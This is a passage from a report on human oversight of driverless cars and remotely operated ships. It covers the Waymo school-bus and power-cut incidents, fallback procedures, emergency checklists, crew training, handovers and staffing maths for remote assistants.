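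The UK government's *Competency Tables* accept a written examination for most of a remote ship operator's skills. An examination can show that a candidate knows the procedure for a faulty sensor, but not that they would notice the fault.

A better test would present an unannounced failure several months after the course, in a form the supervisor has not practised and with no alarm at first. Examiners would record whether the supervisor noticed the failure, identified it and responded correctly, and how much time was left. The test should also include situations in which the automation is right, because otherwise a supervisor who intervened every time would get full marks.

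*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* models part of a supervisor's job. Participants supervised a simulated car with their hands loosely on the wheel and pressed a paddle to take over. They had practice beforehand and each trial lasted 15 seconds, so the experiment could not reproduce the surprise of a first failure or the boredom of a long shift.

Questionnaires are not an adequate substitute, because people can evidently describe a situation well while missing a critical fault. After the Newcastle watch, the seafarers answered questions about their ship, its course and nearby traffic. Those who had missed the compass fault scored slightly better than those who had noticed it, though the difference was not statistically significant.

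Employers could run such tests without endangering anyone. A company could put a recorded scene with a bad proposed manoeuvre into a remote assistant's normal queue, or add a simulated ship to the vessels on an operator's screen. It could test safety drivers and remote drivers by introducing unannounced faults on a closed course.

A few tests would still show little about an individual. Someone who misses one silent failure in four has about a 24 percent chance of catching five out of five. An examiner would need about 300 successes in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that a person misses fewer than one in a hundred. Companies would therefore have to combine results from many supervisors, and could then measure how well a course works but not whether a particular person is safe.

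Combined results could also settle how often people need retraining. A company could test randomly chosen groups of supervisors two, four and six months after training, using the same kinds of unannounced failure. The differences between the groups would show how quickly the skill fades.

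## What procedures apply when the automation asks for help or fails?

When a robotaxi sends a question, an alarm sounds in a remote operations centre or a video link freezes, the supervisor follows a procedure written in advance. Investigators have partly documented a case in which such a procedure went wrong. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, sent a question to a remote assistant and drove on after receiving the wrong answer.

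### The Austin school bus

The facts come from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (3 March 2026). At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

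The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance. After a fourth car had passed the bus, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and so did the car behind it. There was no crash.

The NTSB is still investigating why the assistant answered "No." It has not published the images the assistant saw, how long the answer took or how the car's software had classified the lights. The assistant may have misread the scene, misunderstood the question or pressed the wrong button. Latency is an unlikely explanation because the stop arms were still out after the answer arrived. The assistant worked in the United States, so Waymo's use of staff abroad does not explain the error.

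The NTSB does not seem to have published any further findings by early December 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

A month before the incident, Waymo had recalled its software over a different fault with a similar result. It described the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, but the update could not stop an assistant from giving a wrong answer.

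School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The number of incidents that followed a human's answer to a request for help is not public. This number matters because a faulty help procedure needs a different remedy from faulty software. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026.

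### Designing a request for help

The prompt in Austin combined two questions, so "no" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or that the assistant could not see any signals. Asking the questions separately, with "cannot tell" as a possible answer to each, would remove the ambiguity.

The question also left out what the car would do with the answer. A question about lights can feel like a labelling task, but adding "If you answer no, the car will pass the bus" would show the assistant what a mistake would cause. Asking for permission to pass would make the stakes equally clear, but it would give the driving decision to someone who sees less than the car does. It is probably better to keep the factual question and state what the car will do after each answer.

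The assistant also needs suitable evidence. A still image can catch flashing lights between flashes, so an assistant asked about them needs several seconds of video. In Austin, the three cars in the near lane drove between the Waymo car and the bus, and may have briefly hidden the stop arms. Traffic passing the bus could also have suggested that it was not loading. Nobody has shown that either misled the assistant. For driverless vehicles, the California DMV requires a company's safety case to describe what triggers a request, how long answers take and how the data sent to the assistant supports situation awareness.

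A second person could confirm any answer that lets a stopped car move. If each assistant were wrong once in 100 requests and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on the same request once in 10,000. But two people looking at the same blurred picture tend to make the same mistake, and in Skitka's study, two-person flight crews missed as many events as people working alone. The second assistant would help most by answering without seeing the first answer, preferably using a different camera view. This roughly doubles the work, so it makes sense only for the few types of request where an error could kill someone.

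The car's default action matters more than a second opinion. The Austin car had already stopped, and Texas law required it to remain stopped. Waiting would have caused only a short delay, since a school bus usually moves off within a minute or two. A cautious procedure would therefore keep the car stopped unless it received a clear reason to go. The car would wait if nobody replied, if the reply was "cannot tell" or if the answers conflicted.

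Waiting can also create a new danger, however, such as when a car waits on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance. Waymo's rule about priority vehicles was meant to prevent that kind of obstruction. Designers therefore have to set the default for each type of request and decide which rule takes precedence when two conflict. The November fix did this for school buses by making the duty to remain stopped override the goal of keeping out of the way.

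Escalation rules decide when a request goes to someone more senior. Waymo certifies its Event Response Team, which is based only in the United States, to work with emergency responders and handle the steps after a collision. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only this team could move a stopped vehicle. The Austin case shows a weakness in that kind of restriction, because the answer to a factual question set a stopped car in motion, much as a command to move would have. An escalation rule should therefore depend on what the car will do next, whatever form the assistant's input takes.

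The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a more serious incident eleven days later, in which a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car stopped in its lane almost at once, and the child walked to the kerb with minor injuries. An assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police came. Calling for help before moving the car is sensible, because a car that moves too soon can injure a person it has already hit. The NTSB is still investigating this crash too.

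### May the vehicle reject the answer?

The companies' assurance that their vehicles ignore dangerous advice does not cover manoeuvres that a car can carry out smoothly but should not attempt. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office, Aurora says its automated driving system alone determines how to carry out a suggestion safely. In Austin, however, the advice concerned whether the law allowed the car to move at all.

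A better safeguard would weigh the assistant's answer against the software's own estimate. Suppose the software puts the probability that the signals are on at 90 percent, and assistants give the wrong answer 2 percent of the time in either direction. After a "No", the odds that the signals are on are

(0.90 × 0.02) ÷ (0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 0.18,

which is a probability of about 16 percent. Even a very reliable assistant should not be able to release the car in that case. If the software had started at 50 percent, a "No" would bring the probability down to 2 percent.

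These numbers are illustrative, and 2 percent might still be too high beside a school bus, but they show why a procedure should not treat every "No" alike. When the answer contradicts strong evidence from the sensors, the car should stay put and send the request to a second person. This works only if the software's probabilities are reliable, which a company would have to check against recorded cases.

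Repeated errors also call for a decision about the whole fleet. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating on school-day mornings and afternoons, while students were using its buses. Koopman says Waymo refused, and asks what criteria a company should use to keep operating when it has proof that its cars are breaking a traffic law. He suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from school buses. Without criteria set in advance, the decision is left to people who lose revenue if the cars stop. A company could, for example, decide beforehand to withdraw its cars from school routes after a certain number of violations.

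### When the link slows or fails

A remote driver whose video slows down can reduce speed, as Germany's ordinance requires. If the connection fails altogether, the vehicle has to act without the driver. How long it should wait before treating the link as lost is a compromise. If it reacts to every brief interruption, it will keep stopping in traffic, but if it waits a full second at 30 km/h, it will travel about eight metres without supervision.

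When the link to a remote operator degrades, what happens next depends on why the operator was driving. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated car that reaches roadworks outside its operating limits and calls a remote operator to guide it through. If the link degrades halfway, the operator can no longer control the car properly, and the automated driving system cannot reliably bring it to a safe stop because it was not designed for those conditions. The car might hit a worker or another vehicle, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

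Braking in a straight line is the simplest fallback, but it may be unsafe. In earlier work, some of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in its lane with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that, under their assumptions, this fallback could be considered unsafe. A proper minimal risk manoeuvre has to account for the surroundings, for example by choosing a path to a clear shoulder.

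Companies now choose where to operate mostly by network performance, but a sufficiently reliable connection is almost impossible to guarantee. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose that operating limits for remote operation should depend on whether the vehicle can reach an adequate stop by itself. Under this rule, an operator could guide a car through roadworks only if a dedicated system on board could still perform a safe manoeuvre there. The proposal is convincing as a safety principle, but it would exclude some of the places where remote help is most useful, because a system able to find a safe stop among barriers and workers needs some of the perception that the main system lacked.

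A failed link is less of a problem when a remote assistant only gives advice, because the automated driving system keeps driving. This does not hold if the advice has already taken the car outside its operating limits.

Under the International Maritime Organization's MASS Code, a ship's communication link should survive any single failure. When the link's capacity falls, data are sent in a preset order of priority, so that a collision warning goes before a routine engine log. The system monitors the link against stated requirements and puts the ship into a fallback state if necessary. The engines and electrical systems must be able to support that state without a link, and the ship must be able to anchor remotely or autonomously during it.

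Stopping is often a worse option for a ship than for a car. A ship with its engines stopped in a strong current drifts, possibly towards rocks or other traffic. The Code therefore calls for more than one fallback state to be available at any time, depending on the risk assessment. In open water a ship might hold position, but in a narrow channel it might need to continue slowly to a place where it can anchor.

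Someone also has to decide when normal operation may resume. In Austin the answer from remote assistance was enough to restart the car, while in Santa Monica the car waited for the police. If a car stopped inside its operating limits because it briefly lost its connection, an automatic restart seems reasonable once the connection has recovered and the way is clear. After a collision or an unexplained failure, a person should find out what happened before operation resumes.

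The MASS Code requires designers to define a testable procedure for recovering a ship from a fallback state. It does not specify who approves the recovery, but this is presumably the master, who must also approve any change to the voyage plan. The Code is stricter after a security breach at a remote operations centre. The ship must stay in fallback until it has a secure connection or another location takes control, and the compromised centre may reconnect only after someone has validated its security.

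### Contingency plans, checklists and alarms at sea

If a ship goes beyond its fallback state, its contingency plans apply. The MASS Code makes the company responsible for writing these plans, which have to cover emergencies that involve several locations. For example, a fire in the remote operations centre can endanger a ship hundreds of miles away, so the plan has to cover evacuating the operators and transferring control of the ship to another centre. The plans should also set out how to maintain a minimum connection with the ship, how to reach help ashore and what standby equipment is available.

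The Maritime and Coastguard Agency includes 14 generic emergency checklists in its training descriptor for remote operators. Five cover emergencies in the operators' centre, such as a fire or an operator's sudden illness. The other nine cover emergencies on or around an unmanned vessel, including flooding, piracy and a person in the water.

The checklist for total loss of control has 23 entries, which fall into several stages:

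1. The operator identifies which functions have failed and switches to back-up systems.
2. The operator stops the vessel's work, takes off its speed or holds its position, and puts it into a safe state.
3. The operator sounds the alarm, displays the appropriate signals, calls the master and broadcasts a message over the maritime distress system. Engineers, teams ashore and support vessels come next.
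4. The operator checks the data link, uses the remaining sensors to inspect the vessel, keeps track of nearby traffic and hazards, and informs the coastguard.
5. The operator checks the cybersecurity systems and determines whether someone has attacked the vessel.
6. The operator plots the last known position, course and speed, checks the machinery and how long it can keep running, and confirms whether the vessel is drifting.
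7. The operator starts recovery, coordinates with any support vessel and moves the vessel away from hazards.

The early steps are useful because they limit the danger before anyone knows the cause. The order is less convincing further down. Plotting the last known position is seventeenth, although rescuers need it to estimate where a drifting vessel has gone, and that estimate gets worse with every minute. Moving the vessel away from hazards is twenty-second, and requires the control that the operator has just lost. Calling the master is seventh on this list, although it comes first when control systems fail in the centre.

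These flaws matter less in a classroom than they would on watch. The agency describes the lists as guidance for training providers, says they are not exhaustive and forbids their use as vessel-specific checklists in commercial operations, so an employer has to write its own checklists. A good one would probably list the few urgent actions on the first page. It would also separate the tasks one operator can do alone from those that need a colleague, because one person cannot manoeuvre a failing vessel, call the coastguard and investigate a cyberattack at the same time.

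People can start an emergency checklist only once they know there is an emergency, so the Code includes a chapter on alert management. The chapter builds on the International Maritime Organization's existing rules for alarms on a ship's bridge. Under it, one situation should produce one alert where practicable. Without this rule, a power failure could set off separate alarms for the radar, steering and cameras, and the operator would have to work out that they had the same cause.

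Alerts should give operators enough information to understand the consequences and choose a response, and operators should be able to see which alert is most urgent. Sounds should lead an operator to the station that controls the affected function. Only the operator in charge of that function can silence or acknowledge the alert, though it may appear on other screens for information. This prevents a colleague from silencing an alert the responsible operator has not seen. The master receives alerts at all times. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second alarm sounds automatically in the control stations and throughout the ship.

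The chapter also lists events that should trigger an alert, including entering a fallback state, being unable to enter one when needed, losing a back-up system, and having a critical system about to exceed its operating limits. The last alert gives an operator time to prepare before a failure. Stations that show several ships must sort alerts by ship and let an operator pass one ship's alerts to another station. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship counts as an alarm.

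None of this helps with a fault the system does not recognise, such as the drifting gyrocompass in the Newcastle experiment. Fewer alarms make the real ones easier to notice, but an operator still has to compare instruments when no alarm is sounding.

### When emergency responders need the road

Firefighters and police officers sometimes need an automated vehicle to move but cannot signal to a driver. California's rules give a company 30 seconds to answer a call from an emergency responder. Officials can also clear many vehicles at once by sending what the California DMV calls an "emergency geofencing message", which identifies an area by address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary description. A dispatcher, first responder or police officer can send one. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area, for as long as the official specifies.

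A geofencing message can keep a dozen robotaxis from driving towards a fire, but it does little for a car already stuck beside the fire engine. That car can be ordered to leave, but a hose, a crowd or a closed road may stop it. The same obstacles may also cause it to request help.

A shooting in Austin showed how long it can take a police officer to move a stopped autonomous car. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a video in which bystanders plead with an unresponsive Waymo car to move. An officer scanned a code on its side to contact Waymo, as the company's guide for responders instructs, and got into the front seat about 30 seconds later. He and Waymo then needed nearly a minute to disengage the automated driving system and get the car into a parking garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

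The officer seems to have reached Waymo quickly, but the car was not out of the way until about a minute and a half after he scanned the code. A rule about answering calls therefore covers only the first part of the delay. The time until the road is clear would be a better target, although the company does not control all of it. Speed is also risky, because the person who answers has to be reasonably sure the caller is a real official before unlocking a car or withdrawing a fleet.

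California requires companies to explain in their safety case how they respond to incidents, what they tell responders and how they test their plans, for instance with simulations, dry runs or tabletop exercises. A useful exercise would include a blocked car and a badly worded description of its location, since an intersection that is obvious to a local officer may be ambiguous to a remote assistant in another state.

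### Fixed procedures or judgement?

No study seems to have compared fixed procedures with free judgement among remote supervisors. The best evidence comes from medicine and aviation, and it supports different roles for procedures and judgement.

Checklists help a great deal in emergencies that someone foresaw. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013), Alexander Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-theatre teams through 106 simulated crises such as cardiac arrest. The teams missed 6 percent of the critical steps with checklists and 23 percent when they worked from memory. Remote operators are in a similar position when a link fails or a fire starts, because the situation is stressful but the people who wrote the procedure anticipated it.

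A checklist can also fit the situation badly. In January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 lost thrust in both engines after hitting birds at less than 3,000 feet. According to the NTSB's 2010 accident report, the airline's checklist for this failure was written for aircraft at cruising altitude, and the crew had time for only about a third of it. The captain started the auxiliary power unit well before that step in the checklist, which the crew would not have reached in time by following the list in order. The NTSB concluded that starting it early improved the outcome by keeping electrical power available for the landing on the Hudson River.

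That captain had decades of flying experience and could feel what the aircraft was doing. A remote supervisor usually knows less about the scene and may have joined only seconds earlier, so improvising is harder to justify. People who cannot identify a fault, like most of the Newcastle seafarers, need first steps that are safe whatever the cause, and a fixed procedure can provide them.

Under the International Maritime Organization's MASS Code, operators should follow predefined contingency plans, "adjusted appropriately as needed", and suspend operations if necessary. This wording does not specify who may adjust a plan or how far, so each company will have to settle that in its own procedures.

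Much of this work would suit a rule that lets supervisors depart from a procedure on their own authority only to make the vehicle more cautious, for instance by keeping it stopped despite an instruction to proceed. They would need a second person's agreement to make it less cautious. Under this rule, one assistant could not have sent the Austin car past the bus by answering "No". The rule would work badly at the shooting, where the stationary car was the problem. In a case like that, the procedure should give priority to the judgement of the officer at the scene, who can see things the remote supervisor cannot.

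## How is the work divided, handed over and staffed?

A procedure that requires a second person's agreement works only if that person is willing to object. Airlines learned this from crashes in which somebody in the cockpit had noticed the problem. In December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, Oregon, after circling while the crew dealt with a landing-gear fault. Ten people died. The first officer and the flight engineer had both mentioned the fuel, but neither pressed the captain hard enough. NASA held a workshop on such failures in 1979, and United started one of the first courses in crew resource management in 1981.

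### Training people to work as a crew

Crew resource management trains crews to communicate, share tasks, challenge one another and make decisions. Crews study accidents in a classroom. They practise briefing each other before a task and agreeing who will do what, repeating instructions back so that the speaker can correct a misunderstanding, and raising a concern again in firmer words if the captain ignores it. They then fly a complete simulated flight in which a problem develops, and discuss a recording of it with an instructor.

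The maritime form is called bridge resource management. Officers in charge of a navigational watch have had to know its principles since governments amended the STCW convention in 2010. These include assigning and prioritising people and equipment, speaking up, and drawing on the team's experience. The International Maritime Organization extends these principles to the remote operations centre (ROC) in its MASS Code. It also applies its rules on a ship's working language to remote operators, which matters because crew members can't challenge an order if they misunderstand it.

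There is good evidence that crew resource management training changes behaviour. Paul O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations in *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* (2008) and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Crashes are too rare for such studies to show whether the training prevents them.

Hospitals provide better evidence on outcomes. Julia Neily and colleagues (2010), in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, compared American veterans' hospitals that had introduced team training modelled on aviation's with others that had not yet done so. Deaths after surgery fell by 18 percent in the 74 hospitals with training and by 7 percent in the 34 without it. The study was not a randomised trial, and the programme also introduced briefings and checklists, so the course may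 account for only part of the difference.

The evidence from ships is less encouraging. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Bridge Resource Management Training* (2011), O'Connor compared US Navy officers who had taken the Navy's course with officers who had not, and found no significant difference in their knowledge or attitudes. A company therefore cannot assume that such a course will change how a watch works.

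All of this training assumes that the crew is in one room. Edwin Hutchins's *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), a study of navigation teams on a US Navy ship, describes how sailors caught each other's mistakes because they could see and hear one another's work. The sailors taking bearings outside shared an open telephone line with those plotting the position inside, so everyone heard every figure. A remote operator who shares a watch with people on board loses most of this. Neither side can see when the other's attention is in the wrong place, such as when the officer on the bridge is looking the wrong way or the operator has turned to another ship's alarm.

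Challenging a superior also becomes harder at a distance. If a ship has people on board, an operator ashore who doubts an order has to question the master over a voice link, without seeing the master's face. An open channel and a shared display would restore some of what the sailors on Hutchins's ship had. Crews could also practise questioning orders in the joint emergency drills that the MASS Code already recommends.

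### Who does what

In a remote operations centre, the master commands the ship and is responsible for its safety. A navigator monitors traffic, checks progress against the voyage plan and overrides the autonomous system if necessary. An engineer monitors propulsion, electrical power and other machinery. The CMOROC project adds a system administrator for software and networks.

The International Maritime Organization leaves the exact division of tasks to each project, which records it in a task allocation summary. The ship's minimum safe manning document lists the required positions and whether each is on board or ashore. A company may not give people ashore a task they cannot carry out safely from there.

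The difficult cases involve two roles at once. If an engineer wants to reduce power because a pump is overheating, while the navigator needs speed to get clear of a shipping lane, the master has to choose. The manning chapter of the MASS Code does not limit how many ships one master may command. When an emergency alarm sounds, operators including the master should be able to take control until the emergency is over. A company whose masters command several ships therefore needs to decide in advance who takes over the other ships if one has an emergency.

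Companies that operate autonomous road vehicles divide the work by type of problem. Besides its remote assistants and Event Response Team, Waymo has a rider support team that talks to passengers. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) also describes incident managers who work around the clock, coordinate the response to a crisis and can call on more than 100 specialists. Field crews retrieve cars that cannot continue.

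Tesla's letter to Senator Markey describes a broader job, in which the same operator can give the car guidance, talk to its passengers, unlock its doors, restart its systems and, as a last resort, drive it slowly. This avoids handing a case from one person to another. Waymo's use of specialists means an assistant doesn't have to calm a passenger while judging a junction, but each extra specialist adds a handover where information can get lost.

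### Handing over

A structured handover can prevent a good deal of harm, at least in medicine. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer et al., 2014) followed nine hospitals that taught junior doctors to hand over patients in a fixed order. The departing doctor described how ill the patient was, summarised the case, listed the remaining tasks and explained what might go wrong. The arriving doctor then repeated back the main points. Medical errors fell by 23 percent, and handovers took no longer. The study compared results before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed.

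The same approach suits supervisors, though the information differs.

| Handover | What the person taking over needs to know |
|---|---|
| Between watches | The master's standing orders; position, course, speed and draught; tides, weather and visibility; the condition of equipment and known compass errors; nearby ships; hazards ahead |
| Between ship and shore | All of the above; which functions are moving and which are staying; the quality of the link and its back-up; faulty systems; how close the ship is to its operating limits; the fallback states available; who is on board; anything agreed with other ships by radio |
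| Between remote assistant and field staff | The vehicle's exact position, lane and direction; why it stopped; what the assistant has tried; whether anyone is inside; damage or fire; whether the vehicle could still move; instructions from the police; who may restart it |

The first row comes from the STCW Code, which also has two rules about when to hand over that a remote operations centre could adopt unchanged. An officer who is avoiding a hazard must finish the manoeuvre before handing over. An officer who believes the relief is unfit to take over must keep the watch and tell the master. On a ship, the relieving officer also waits for their eyes to adjust to the dark. The equivalent ashore is for the relieving operator to spend a few minutes at the screens while the previous operator is still in charge.

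A handover from ship to shore involves both control and command. Control of the steering can move between two stations while the same master remains responsible, but command changes only when another master takes over. If a crew takes a ship out of port and then leaves it to sail unmanned, both have to move ashore. The timing depends on the rule that the master stays on board while anyone else is there, so the master taking over ashore has to be ready before the last person leaves the ship.

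In a careful transfer of control, the operator ashore would first check the link and the displays, listen to the briefing and repeat the critical points. The officer on board would then hand over, and the operator would make a small change of heading to confirm that the ship responds. Both would check that their displays show the same location in control. The officer would stay on the bridge until these checks were done, ready to take the ship back if it did not respond.

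Remote assistants at Waymo hand over almost nothing because each request stands alone, which makes shift changes easy. The company's example shifts also overlap by an hour, with one ending at 2 p.m. and the next starting at 1 p.m. However, when a car has a persistent problem, its second request may go to an assistant who knows nothing about the first. Showing the assistant the car's last few requests would probably fix most of this.

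The handover to field staff carries more physical risk. According to Motional's letter, the company may send people to a car if an assistant cannot resolve the situation remotely. A stopped car may clear the fault by itself and drive off just as a technician steps in front of it. The assistant should immobilise the car before anyone approaches, tell the technician that it is immobilised, and keep it that way until the technician reports being clear.

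### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and other robotics researchers developed a simple estimate in the early 2000s, which they called fan-out. Suppose a car drives for 20 minutes between requests and each request takes one minute. A full cycle lasts 21 minutes and uses one minute of the assistant's time, so one assistant can serve at most 21 such cars:

fan-out = (time a vehicle can be left alone ÷ time needed to serve it) + 1 = (20 ÷ 1) + 1 = 21

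The estimate assumes that the vehicles are alike, that they need help at different times, and that the assistant switches between them instantly and works every minute of the shift. It is therefore an upper limit and a poor staffing target.

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell dropped some of these assumptions in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). They included the time a drone spends waiting because its operator is busy, is still working out what is going on or has not noticed that the drone needs attention. This reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, and operators' failure to notice was the largest cause. Even when the drones were so automated that operators dealt only with exceptions, predicted capacity fell by 36 percent.

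If a robotaxi detects that it needs help and sends a request, the assistant has much less to watch for, but still has to understand an unfamiliar street. If that adds a minute to each request in the example above, the fan-out drops from 21 to 11.

Most experiments that vary the number of vehicles come from military research. For *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16. The results also suggested that performance declines markedly once people are busy more than 70 percent of the time. The second finding is more useful for staffing a road or ship centre because it does not depend on the type of vehicle.

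The number of vehicles one person should supervise also depends on what the automation takes over. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2005), Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Dervon Chang had 36 pilots fly one or two simulated drones. An autopilot and spoken alerts each reduced workload and improved performance. A number that is safe with one version of the software may therefore be too high or needlessly low with the next.

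Too little work is also a problem. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings and colleagues gave people four hours of supervision with very little to do, and the participants were distracted for almost half of that time. Too little work is probably a more common danger than too much for people supervising ships, which may need nothing for hours. MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned cargo ships that ended in 2015, assumed that one operator would watch six ships. Watching six quiet ships may keep an operator more alert than watching one, but the operator may struggle if two need help at the same time.

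Figures Waymo published in February 2026 work out to about 43 vehicles for each assistant on duty. Some of those vehicles would have been parked or charging, so the number on the road was lower. Nobody outside the company can tell whether 43 is a lot, because Waymo keeps the frequency of requests to assistants confidential.

### Waiting for an answer

Fan-out is an average, but requests arrive unevenly. In the early twentieth century, the Danish engineer Agner Erlang worked out a formula for how many callers would have to wait for a line. Telephone companies have used it ever since, and it applies equally well to a pool of remote assistants.

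Take an invented fleet that sends 250 requests an hour, each of which occupies an assistant for 60 seconds on average. That is 4.17 hours of work every hour. With six assistants on duty, each is busy 69 percent of the time. If requests arrive at random and their lengths vary randomly, Erlang's formula gives the chance that all six are busy when a new request arrives. With load *a* = 4.17 and staff *c* = 6:

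B = (aᶜ ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a) ≈ 23.8

chance of waiting = B ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a⁵/5! + B) ≈ 23.8 ÷ (48.9 + 23.8) ≈ 0.33

mean delay = 0.33 × 60 seconds ÷ (6 − 4.17) ≈ 11 seconds

About one request in three has to wait. The average delay across all requests, including those answered immediately, is 11 seconds. The table shows the effect of changing the demand or the arrangement.

| Requests an hour | Staff | Time busy | Requests that wait | Mean delay |
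|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | One pool of six | 69% | 33% | 11 seconds |
| 250 | Two separate groups of three | 69% | 48% | 32 seconds |
| 340 | One pool of six | 94% | 85% | About 2½ minutes |
| 2,500 | One pool of six | 100% | Practically all | Grows without limit |

Splitting the staff into two groups triples the delay, because someone in one group may be idle while cars wait for the other. California's requirement to certify assistants for each type of request can have the same effect if few people hold several certificates. The third row is more worrying, because a rise in demand of only 36 percent makes the delay 14 times longer. A centre can therefore seem comfortably staffed until shortly before it is overwhelmed.

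At ten times the normal demand, 2,500 requests arrive an hour and six assistants can answer only 360. After ten minutes about 357 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait about an hour. In a real fleet, the queue would stop growing once every car was stopped and waiting for help. The company would need at least 42 assistants to keep up.

The formula also assumes that requests are independent. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), by Andrew Daw, Robert Hampshire and Jamol Pender, examines requests that arrive in groups, with autonomous vehicles as one example. A large call centre can normally keep a proportionally smaller reserve than a small one, because random peaks partly cancel out. The paper found no such reduction as the groups get larger. A robotaxi company whose cars all run the same software in the same city should expect large groups of requests.

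### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for an answer before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog that delayed answers and added to the congestion.

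According to its January filing to the utilities commission, Waymo detected the first failed signals at noon and noticed no particular difficulty for several hours. At about 3 p.m. it began recalling some cars because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. In the filing, Waymo does not explain why requests surged at that time, but the sun had just set, which may have made dark junctions harder to interpret.

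Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of these stops, and crews or other people had to retrieve the car after the others. That means at most 63 retrievals, which fits the city's figure of more than 60 vehicles, reported in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026). Waymo says not all the stops were related to dark signals, because some cars were stuck in traffic. That is fair, but waiting Waymo cars had also caused some of that traffic.

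The account roughly matches the last row of the table, but an exact comparison is impossible because Waymo published neither the number of requests nor the number of assistants on duty. The formula also leaves out something that made the real event worse. A car waiting for an answer blocks other cars, which may then stop and ask for help themselves, so a backlog can lead to more requests. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Answering requests in order of arrival is inefficient then, and assistants should free the car at the front first, even if one behind it asked earlier.

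The surge also affected the hotline for emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called it 31 times and that emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had delayed the hotline too, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. A hotline needs dedicated staff because the events that make firefighters call often also cause the cars to request help. City officials and Waymo agreed at the hearing that companies rely too heavily on first responders to move disabled cars.

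Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The 55 minutes between the surge and the suspension support his view, since the backlog grows while the cars stay on the road. But the company had also designed the cars to request confirmation and wait, a precaution from its early deployment that it had not adapted to a much larger fleet.

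Waymo now has an internal alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask for help less often. Reducing demand is sensible, because no company will keep seven times its usual staff on call for a rare evening. But it means the cars make more decisions without a second check when the streets are most confusing. The changes are also specific to power cuts, and an earthquake or a faulty map update could produce a different surge. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are, then adds people, moves work to another centre or withdraws cars, which would let it respond to any of these surges.

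### Rules on manning and working hours

Neither the MASS Code's manning chapter nor California's section on remote assistants sets a maximum number of vehicles per person. The California DMV requires companies that use remote assistance to describe how they assign requests and how they decide how many assistants must be available at any time. The rule, which dates from four months after the power cut, does not limit how long a car's request can wait or require a plan for a surge, so a company could comply by calculating staffing for ordinary days. The department could also ask how long the fleet would take to stop safely if every car in one district requested help within the same ten minutes.

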